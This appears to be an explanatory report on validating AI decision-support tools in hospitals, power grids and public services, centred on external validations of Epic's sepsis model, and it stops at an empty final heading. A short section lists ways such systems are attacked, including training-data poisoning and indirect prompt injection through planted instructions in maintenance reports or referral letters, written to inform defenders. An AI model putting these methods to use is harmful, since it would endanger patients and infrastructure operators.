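# Validating AI decision support in critical infrastructure, energy and public services

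## What decision support is, and what a test score does and does not show

Decision support is software that recommends, ranks, warns or forecasts while a person or another system makes the decision. Examples include a program that warns a nurse of a dangerous infection, one that picks out benefit applications for a closer look, and one that offers a control-room operator several ways to relieve an overloaded power line. In older tools, an engineer or a committee wrote the rule that turned readings into advice. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past cases and the model then produces advice for new ones. Because nobody writes down the rule in these tools, people can't read it to learn when it holds. They have to find out through validation, which means gathering evidence that a system does its job acceptably in the setting where they will use it.

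Decision support tools differ in how much they leave the person to decide. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, software supports a clinician if it is meant to inform or influence a decision, but not if it replaces or directs the clinician's judgment. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of AI involvement in running power grids, railways and air traffic. At the first level, the AI gathers information and may suggest options, but the operator carries out every action. At the second, both can decide and act. At the third, the software runs by itself, and the operator directs it and steps in when something breaks. The paper places GridOptions, one of the first AI-based support tools in a grid control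 room, at the first level because it proposes plans and the operator chooses and acts.

### From measurement to consequence

A model takes in a measurement and produces an output, the output becomes a recommendation, a person reads it and takes an action, and the action has a consequence. The advice does good or harm only through that consequence. Any step can fail while the others work, as a warning for sepsis (the body's life-threatening response to an infection) can illustrate.

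A model can fail because its input data are measured differently. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case in which a sepsis model stops working at a second hospital because different monitors there produce different data for the same patient. A model can also go out of date. Doctors redefined sepsis in 2016, from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, and a model fitted to the old diagnoses still predicts the old condition. Someone must also choose the cut-off at which a risk score becomes a recommendation to check the patient, and one that suits an intensive care unit may cause too many false alarms on a general ward.

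The nurse may then follow a wrong alarm because the system is usually right, or dismiss a correct one because the last nine were wrong. Even a nurse who believes the alarm may be unable to act on it because no doctor is free for two hours. A correct alarm that leads to prompt action may still not help the patient if the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

A score computed on stored patient records tests the model and, at most, the cut-off, but not the accuracy of the measurements or any step from the nurse onwards.

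### What a benchmark score estimates

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the method to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. The makers of a benchmark choose a problem, such as reading handwritten digits. They collect examples with known answers and split them into one part for training and another for testing. They then choose a metric, such as the share of wrong answers, and a public leaderboard ranks the models by it.

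The score is an average. Let f be the model, xᵢ the input of test case i, yᵢ the correct answer, and ℓ a measure of how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Over n test cases,

test error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

We want to know the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error on new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that are together sufficient to justify inferring it from a test score. The test cases must be independent of the model, which normally means that developers did not train on them. They must also be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. The inference applies to a particular hospital or substation only if the test cases came from there.

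The estimate can change even when new test data are collected by the same procedure as the old. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new pictures this way for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs at the centre of the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, and tested well-known models on them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Newer and better models lost less, which led Recht and colleagues to blame subtle differences in the pictures rather than years of tuning to the old test. A laboratory can accept this if it only wants to know which of two designs is better, but a hospital needs the actual error rate on its own wards, and error rates carry over to new data much less well than rankings do.

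Test scores are also often reported without their uncertainty. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. The difference between two language models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their test items from datasets that were easy to get.

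A benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

Better benchmarks solve part of this problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a July 2026 programme in which NIST keeps the test data away from developers so that the questions cannot leak into training. This protects the test's independence, but the questions may not resemble the work of a given office. A system with a high average score can also still be unreliable from one run to the next. After more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy is necessary but insufficient and that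 evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective.

Even an accurate estimate of error is not enough to decide whether to act on the output. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that the rule for acting reflect the real costs and benefits, be fair across subgroups, and not harm the wider system. These conditions all depend on where the output is used, and a leaderboard contains no information about that setting.

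### When the data change

Dataset shift is any difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, P(X) describes how common different inputs are, and P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given the input.

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- In label shift, P(Y), the share of cases with the outcome, changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, so that cases of each kind look as they did before.
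- In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes: the same input now goes with a different outcome. The textbook version holds P(X) fixed.

| | Hospital | Power grid | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A model built on younger patients meets older ones | A winter brings temperatures that were rare in the training years | More self-employed people apply, under the same rules |
| Label shift | The disease is rarer here but has the same symptoms | Faults become more common on ageing lines, with the same sensor traces | Mistaken claims become rarer but look as they did before |
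| Concept shift | A new treatment protocol changes which patients recover | Heat pumps change how much power a town draws at a given temperature | A new law changes who qualifies on a given income |

The hospital examples follow Butler and colleagues. The nearest published parallel for the benefits office is lending. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy or the economy as a common example of concept shift. Hospitals experienced a large shift during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* recounts that people with milder illnesses stayed away while high-risk patients came in, which disrupted the models hospitals used to predict how many patients they would have.

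Real changes seldom fit a single row of the table. Butler and colleagues judge that mixed shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and misidentifying the type of shift leads to the wrong fix. In their hypothetical sepsis case, analysts notice that the inputs differ between the two hospitals and reweight the data, a standard correction for covariate shift. Performance hardly improves, because the new monitors have changed the relation between the readings and the illness. The right fix is to make the measurements consistent.

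Label shift can make an alarm less reliable even though sick patients look exactly as sick patients did in the test. Suppose a warning has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it goes off for 80% of the cases that have the outcome, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the cases that do not. If the developers test it on 1,000 cases, half of them positive, it goes off for 400 of the 500 positive cases and 50 of the 500 negative ones, so 400 of its 450 alarms, or 89%, are right.

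On a ward where 7% of patients have the condition, 70 of every 1,000 patients have it. The warning goes off for 56 of them and for 93 of the 930 others, so only 56 of the 149 alarms (38%) are right, even though the model and the symptoms are the same. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89% because the ward has a larger share of healthy patients, for whom the warning is more often right, but a warning that never went off would be 93% accurate.

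*Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct a model's stated probabilities with Bayes' theorem when the new share of positive cases is known. This restores calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event happens. It does not remove the 93 false alarms. Reducing them requires a better model or a higher cut-off, which usually means missing more sick patients. With 99% specificity and the same sensitivity, about 86% of the alarms on this ward would be right. Concept shift has no such simple correction, because the relation between input and outcome has changed in an unknown way.

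### When someone tampers

Unlike dataset shift, which can happen without anyone intending it, adversarial misuse is the deliberate manipulation of a system's inputs, training data or instructions, or the use of a system for a harmful purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the technical attacks for NIST, but decision support needs a slightly wider list.

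- An attacker can tamper with the inputs at the moment of use. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led vision systems to take stop signs for speed limit signs. False readings from a substation's sensors would be the counterpart on a grid.
- An attacker can poison the training data, planting examples that make the finished model worse in general or wrong on chosen cases.
- Where the system contains a language model, someone can plant instructions in a document that it will later process, such as a maintenance report or a referral letter. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
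- The people under assessment can game the system. Applicants learn which answers lower a risk score and give those answers, with no hacking involved. The NIST index of attacks has no separate entry for this.
- Authorised users can misuse it. A caseworker with a valid password might look up a neighbour's risk score. The NIST index lists misuse only for generative AI, by way of prompt injection.

A low average error gives poor protection against deliberate attacks, because the average weights each input by how often it occurs. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000. In ordinary use, that failure may never happen at a moment when it matters. But an attacker who finds the input can send it every time and choose when to send it, so the victim's failure rate becomes 100%. The test estimated the average error over P(X), and the attacker has replaced P(X) with a different distribution.

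Random tests seldom find rare failures, and running more of them helps little, so testers have to search for those failures deliberately. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers to find failures. A red team that finds none has tried only the attacks it could think of, with the time and access it had, so evidence about who can reach the inputs and the training data also matters. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme separates red-teaming from ordinary model testing and from field tests with human users because evaluators use them to answer different questions.

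### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

For systems that have to work nearly every time, an upper limit on the failure rate matters more than an average error. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a technique for establishing such a limit, which mechanical and electrical engineers have long used, and applies it to models that sort cases into two classes.

Let p be the chance of failure on a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, ask how a system sitting exactly at that rate would fare. Its chance of a clean run drops to 5% when 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

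n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the failure rate. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that, in the classical sense, the 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This is easily mistaken for the probability that this particular system meets the limit, which also depends on what assessors had reason to believe beforehand. The figure of 1 in 10,000 was the target for a hardwired back-up safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in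 Britain, while the software-based primary system had a less strict target of 1 in 1,000.

Much beyond that, testing would take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They put the expected test time at more than a million years for a single copy of the system and more than 100,000 years for ten copies running in parallel.

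Independence between trials is the condition most likely to fail. Thirty thousand grid readings at one-minute intervals cover only three weeks of one season, and each is nearly the same as the one before. Salako and Zhao analyse the extreme case, where every success guarantees another success. The whole run then provides no more information than its first trial, and a system that exceeds the limit can pass with a probability of up to 0.9999, however long the run. They also show that if an assessor slightly suspects such correlation and reads the evidence as cautiously as possible, confidence should rise at first and then fall towards zero as trials without failure accumulate. A record without failures may mean that the tests were easy or that nobody could recognise a failure.

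The trials must also match the conditions of use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to have the same probability of occurring in testing as in real operation. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) explains that a pass rate would be suitable for estimating a learned model's failure rate if failures were equally likely for every input and the sample were large enough, but that the known weaknesses of these models are not evenly distributed.

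A test result may no longer apply when conditions change. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) splits the overall failure rate into a part inside the intended scope and a part outside it, each weighted by how often such cases occur. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 cases inside its scope. If 1% of the cases it meets now fall outside that scope, and it fails on a tenth of those, the overall rate is about 1 in 900. The 30,000 trials may all have been sound, but they reflected conditions in which the out-of-scope cases did not occur.

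Few decision-support models could get through a trial without an error if they were judged on their output alone. The warning in the earlier example misses one sick patient in five. The failures worth counting are those that get past the staff and other safeguards and cause harm, so trials need to test the whole system, including the staff.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It must specify a tolerable level of harm and provide evidence for each step from measurement to consequence. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence for the model, but the other steps need their own evidence, such as instrument checks, trials with the staff who will use the tool, and records of what happened after they acted.

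The setting is defined as an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which tests have shown the system to work. Someone then has to monitor whether conditions are still within that range. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST's outline of planned guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of plant-monitoring software that operators harden against adversarial input and also check for changes "outside verified regions of validity". Once conditions leave the envelope, the argument no longer covers the system's advice, and staff need a fallback, either a procedure or a simpler system that takes over.

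## Sepsis warnings in American hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells the electronic records system the program runs in, built the model and reported that it worked well. Other researchers then validated it externally, meaning they tested it on data from a place or period not used to build it, and got much worse results.

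### What the model predicts

The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input xⱼ by a fixed weight bⱼ, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ)))

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the model's inputs as demographic data, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. Many hospitals recalculate the score every 15 or 20 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, and a typical hospital sends an alert at a score of 5 or 6.

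Epic developed its sepsis prediction model using records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. To label sepsis in these records, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

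The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, ran an early test outside those three systems and also took their sepsis cases from billing codes. Across 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals in Colorado, the model had an AUC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the simpler warning score the hospitals already used. But it reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first measured the patient's lactate, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model was not running in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

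### The Michigan study

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63. The results below are for alerts at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range.

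| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis at any point in the stay. Re-examining patients at every high score to find sepsis in the next four hours would have taken 109 evaluations for each case.

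Clinicians were already doing better without the model. About 60% of the patients it missed still received antibiotics in time. Of all patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

Epic disputed the conclusions. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before launch. It said a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic rejected the charge of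 secrecy, saying that customers can see the full formula and the accuracy figures.

The company was right that each hospital has to choose its own threshold. But a higher threshold would have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and no choice of threshold changes the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but the model raised alerts in about 38 hospitalisations for each of them.

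### Why the two results differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the difference to what Epic counted as sepsis and when Epic said it began. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are a poor record of who had sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

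Changing the definition of sepsis can by itself change a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model's second version on one set of patients under three accepted definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition common in research), and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition.

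The timing of the scores made a bigger difference to the model's measured accuracy. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders enter the record that the model uses, so the score rises partly because the doctor is already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults that measured this effect in the first version of the model. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. For the same model and hospital, the figure was 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53% using only scores from before a blood culture was ordered, so most of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores that arrived after doctors already suspected sepsis.

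The model's performance also varied with the patients a hospital treated. A later study of the first version covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker people. If so, sepsis is hard to predict at a large teaching hospital like Michigan's, and a good result at a community hospital would be weak evidence of how the model performs there.

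### What the area under the curve leaves out

The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so unlike the share of correct alerts, it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases at both, 20% of the alerts were correct in Cleveland and 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

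The usual way of calculating the AUC also leaves out the timing of alerts. The model produces dozens of scores during a stay, and researchers commonly keep only the highest. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with an hour-by-hour assessment of the scores for the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. With one score per stay, the model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When the scores were assessed hour by hour, its AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

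Part of the gap exists because the two methods measure different things, but the first also makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarm. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The hourly method has weaknesses too, since its results depend on the time windows researchers choose.

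Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the hourly AUC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms caused later correct alerts to be muted in patients who went on to develop sepsis.

A warning system's effectiveness also depends on how much time staff have for alerts. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used Epic scores from 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals to show that an algorithm with a higher AUC can produce a less effective warning system. A busy ward can act only on the patients with the highest scores, while the AUC also depends on how well the algorithm ranks the others.

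### When the patients changed

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the first version under dataset shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

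The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This would raise the share of patients who set off alerts, but not the total number of alerts. The extra alerts must have come from new patients who set off the model more often than those they replaced. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the extra alerts were correct. Even correct alerts could have misled staff, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections and COVID-19 is viral. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

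### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition and lets each hospital retrain it on local records. According to Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the first version.

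Three validations from 2026 give similar results when the threshold is set to catch about 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Set-up | Encounters | AUC per stay | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Locally trained, alerts live, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Locally trained, alerts hidden, nine hospitals | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
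| Tuttle and colleagues | Not locally trained, alerts hidden, three hospitals | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. When Wong and colleagues ran the old one silently on the same patients, its AUC was 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues had more mixed results. They found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they removed scores after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores after the first lactate order.

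Most alerts are still false. Staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The model is weakest among the sickest patients. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard sepsis scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of the total.

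None of the three studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that has linked Epic's model to better outcomes. That study compared periods before and after launch and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterwards. However, it identified patients by billing code, and staff watching for sepsis tend to record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. A randomised trial would avoid that problem.

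### Monitoring after launch

A validation covers a few months at particular hospitals, and conditions change afterwards. Most clinical AI tools never get another systematic evaluation once they are in use, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, and few hospitals have the money or an obligation to do one.

Monitoring a sepsis warning system starts with its inputs, because they are available immediately. Staff track how often each measurement is missing and whether its typical values have shifted. These checks can reveal a new laboratory machine, a change in coding practice or a different mix of patients. They can't show whether the warnings have become worse, since many changes in the inputs are harmless.

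Alert rates come next and are also available the same day. A hospital needs both the total number of alerts and the share of patients who set one off. During the pandemic the share more than doubled while the total rose by less than half, and the total determines the nurses' workload. Someone also needs the authority to pause the alerts, as Michigan did.

Checking calibration takes longer because it requires outcomes. Analysts group patients by predicted risk and compare the prediction with the share who developed sepsis. The AUC cannot replace this check, because if every patient's true risk doubled, the ranking could stay the same while every stated probability was wrong. In the second version, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so the hospital first has to work out from its own records what risk each score corresponds to.

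*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking each prediction as its outcome becomes known. A simpler approach is to set review dates and triggers in advance. In an example plan from *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, staff review calibration every quarter and revalidate the model if the condition's frequency shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72.

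Analysts can't judge a prediction about the next 24 hours until those hours have passed, and billing codes usually arrive only after the patient is discharged. A model can therefore deteriorate for some time before the calibration figures show it, which makes the cruder checks on inputs and alerts useful.

### When good treatment makes a warning look wrong

Outcome data can also make a model look less accurate than it is, because staff act on its alerts and prevent some of the cases it predicted. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if nobody saw the model's output. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 cases. The records now contain 20 cases among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest. The positive predictive value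 appears to be 20% and the sensitivity 67%, although the model's accuracy has not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a system that had helped prevent 20 cases.

In simulations by Ansari, Baur and Admon (*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, 2026), the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the positive predictive value by about 65%, when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16.

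One remedy is to hide the output for randomly chosen patients and measure performance on them. This works, but once doctors rely on a warning, withholding it may put those patients at risk. Another is to track deaths or other final outcomes, though these also change with the seasons and with other improvements in care. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead. If D is the outcome, A is an alert and CE is the change in the overall rate of the outcome that the model has caused, then

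true positive predictive value = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the example, preventing 20 cases among 1,000 patients makes CE equal to −0.02, and P(A) is 0.1. The correction gives 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, which is the true value.

CE, or how well the treatment works, is hard to estimate. Analysts have to rely on ordinary records, in which sicker patients are more likely to get the treatment, and they can't test whether they have accounted for every such difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also covers only models that make a single prediction per patient or encounter, so it does not yet apply to one that updates its score every 15 minutes.

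Sepsis alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 studies count an infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then meet the definition that the model was predicting. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 2026 results. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, and the old version had already been sending alerts, so the effect was probably small.

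### Silent trials and small hospitals

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on live data but hides its output from clinicians, so the alerts can't affect outcomes. The trial has to take place before launch. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

A silent trial of the first version at Michigan would have shown that it set off alerts for 18% of patients and was wrong in 88% of those cases. Comparing the time of each score with the time of the first blood culture order would also have shown that the model could barely distinguish patients with sepsis from other patients before doctors suspected it. A silent trial requires only the scores and the hospital's own records, not the model's formula, but it doesn't show how nurses and doctors would respond to the alerts.

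A hospital also finds its threshold through local revalidation, a fresh test on its own recent patients. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. Epic recommended 25 for initial evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At Michigan, where a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, 25 would have missed more than 40%. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, where the equivalent threshold was 37, 25 would have produced more false alarms than necessary to catch 60% of cases.

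The computing for validation costs little because the model already runs inside the records system. The larger expense is staff who can extract the data, apply a definition of sepsis and check a sample of records by hand. Fierce Healthcare reported that an editorial published with the Michigan study called on health systems to support data scientists for this work, but a small hospital may not have any data scientists.

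A small hospital also has too few sepsis cases to measure a model's accuracy quickly. The study by Dutta and colleagues included two critical access hospitals, the American category for small, mostly rural ones. Together they had 102 sepsis cases among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, or about nine cases a month each. A hospital needs about 370 cases to measure a sensitivity near 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Collecting them would take one of these hospitals more than three years, and by then its patients, its laboratory or the model itself might have changed. Retraining is even less feasible. The health system trained its local version on about 250,000 encounters, which would take one of these hospitals some 20 years to collect, although a useful model might need fewer.

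Small hospitals could share the work. Wong and colleagues had each health system analyse its own data by a common method, then combined the results without sharing patient records. Ten hospitals of this size would together reach 370 cases in about four months. The model could still fail at one hospital without the combined figure showing it, so each hospital would have to monitor its own inputs and alert rates, which takes days rather than years.

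## Clinical trials of the person and the model together

A silent trial can't show what staff would do with a model's advice. Researchers find that out with a randomised trial, in which they randomly select which patients, calls or clinicians get the tool. Apart from the tool, the groups then differ only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large those chance differences are likely to be. If outcomes in a large enough trial are nearly the same with and without the tool, the tool has made little difference, however accurate its model is.

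### Why a more accurate model may change little

Advice can change a decision only when the person and the model disagree. Suppose that a clinician working alone would be right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a model in 900. Both are right in 740 cases and both are wrong in 40. In 160 cases only the model is right, and in 60 only the clinician is. Let u be the share of the 160 in which the clinician accepts the good advice, and b the share of the 60 in which the clinician gives in to bad advice. Then

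change in correct decisions = 160u − 60b

A clinician who accepts a quarter of the model's good advice and half of its bad advice corrects 40 errors and makes 30 new ones. The clinician is then right in 81% of cases, barely more than when working alone and well below the model's 90%. A clinician who accepts three-quarters of the good advice and a tenth of the bad advice is right in 91.4% of cases, more than either the clinician or the model alone. Both clinicians use the same model, and its benchmark score doesn't measure how much of its good or bad advice they accept.

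*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from using the model.

### Alerts to emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen

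An emergency dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest before telling the caller to start chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analysed calls in Copenhagen and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Over 16 months, the model recognised 85.0% of the confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

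Whenever the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or not. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the model generated its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

The trial's design left dispatchers little room to improve. Only calls that the model had flagged entered the trial, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those arrests unaided, presumably because the signs that triggered the model were often obvious to them too. The researchers had planned for a gain of ten percentage points, which would have required dispatchers to recognise nearly every arrest. With 654 arrests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +7 points, which rules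 out a gain that large but not a smaller one. If the observed difference was real, the alerts helped dispatchers recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

Dispatchers had some reason to distrust the alerts, since only 17.8% were correct, compared with 55.8% of their own suspicions. Still, Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and raised the number of emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. The model was also out of service for a quarter of all calls, which a test on stored recordings would not have shown.

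### Breast screening in Sweden

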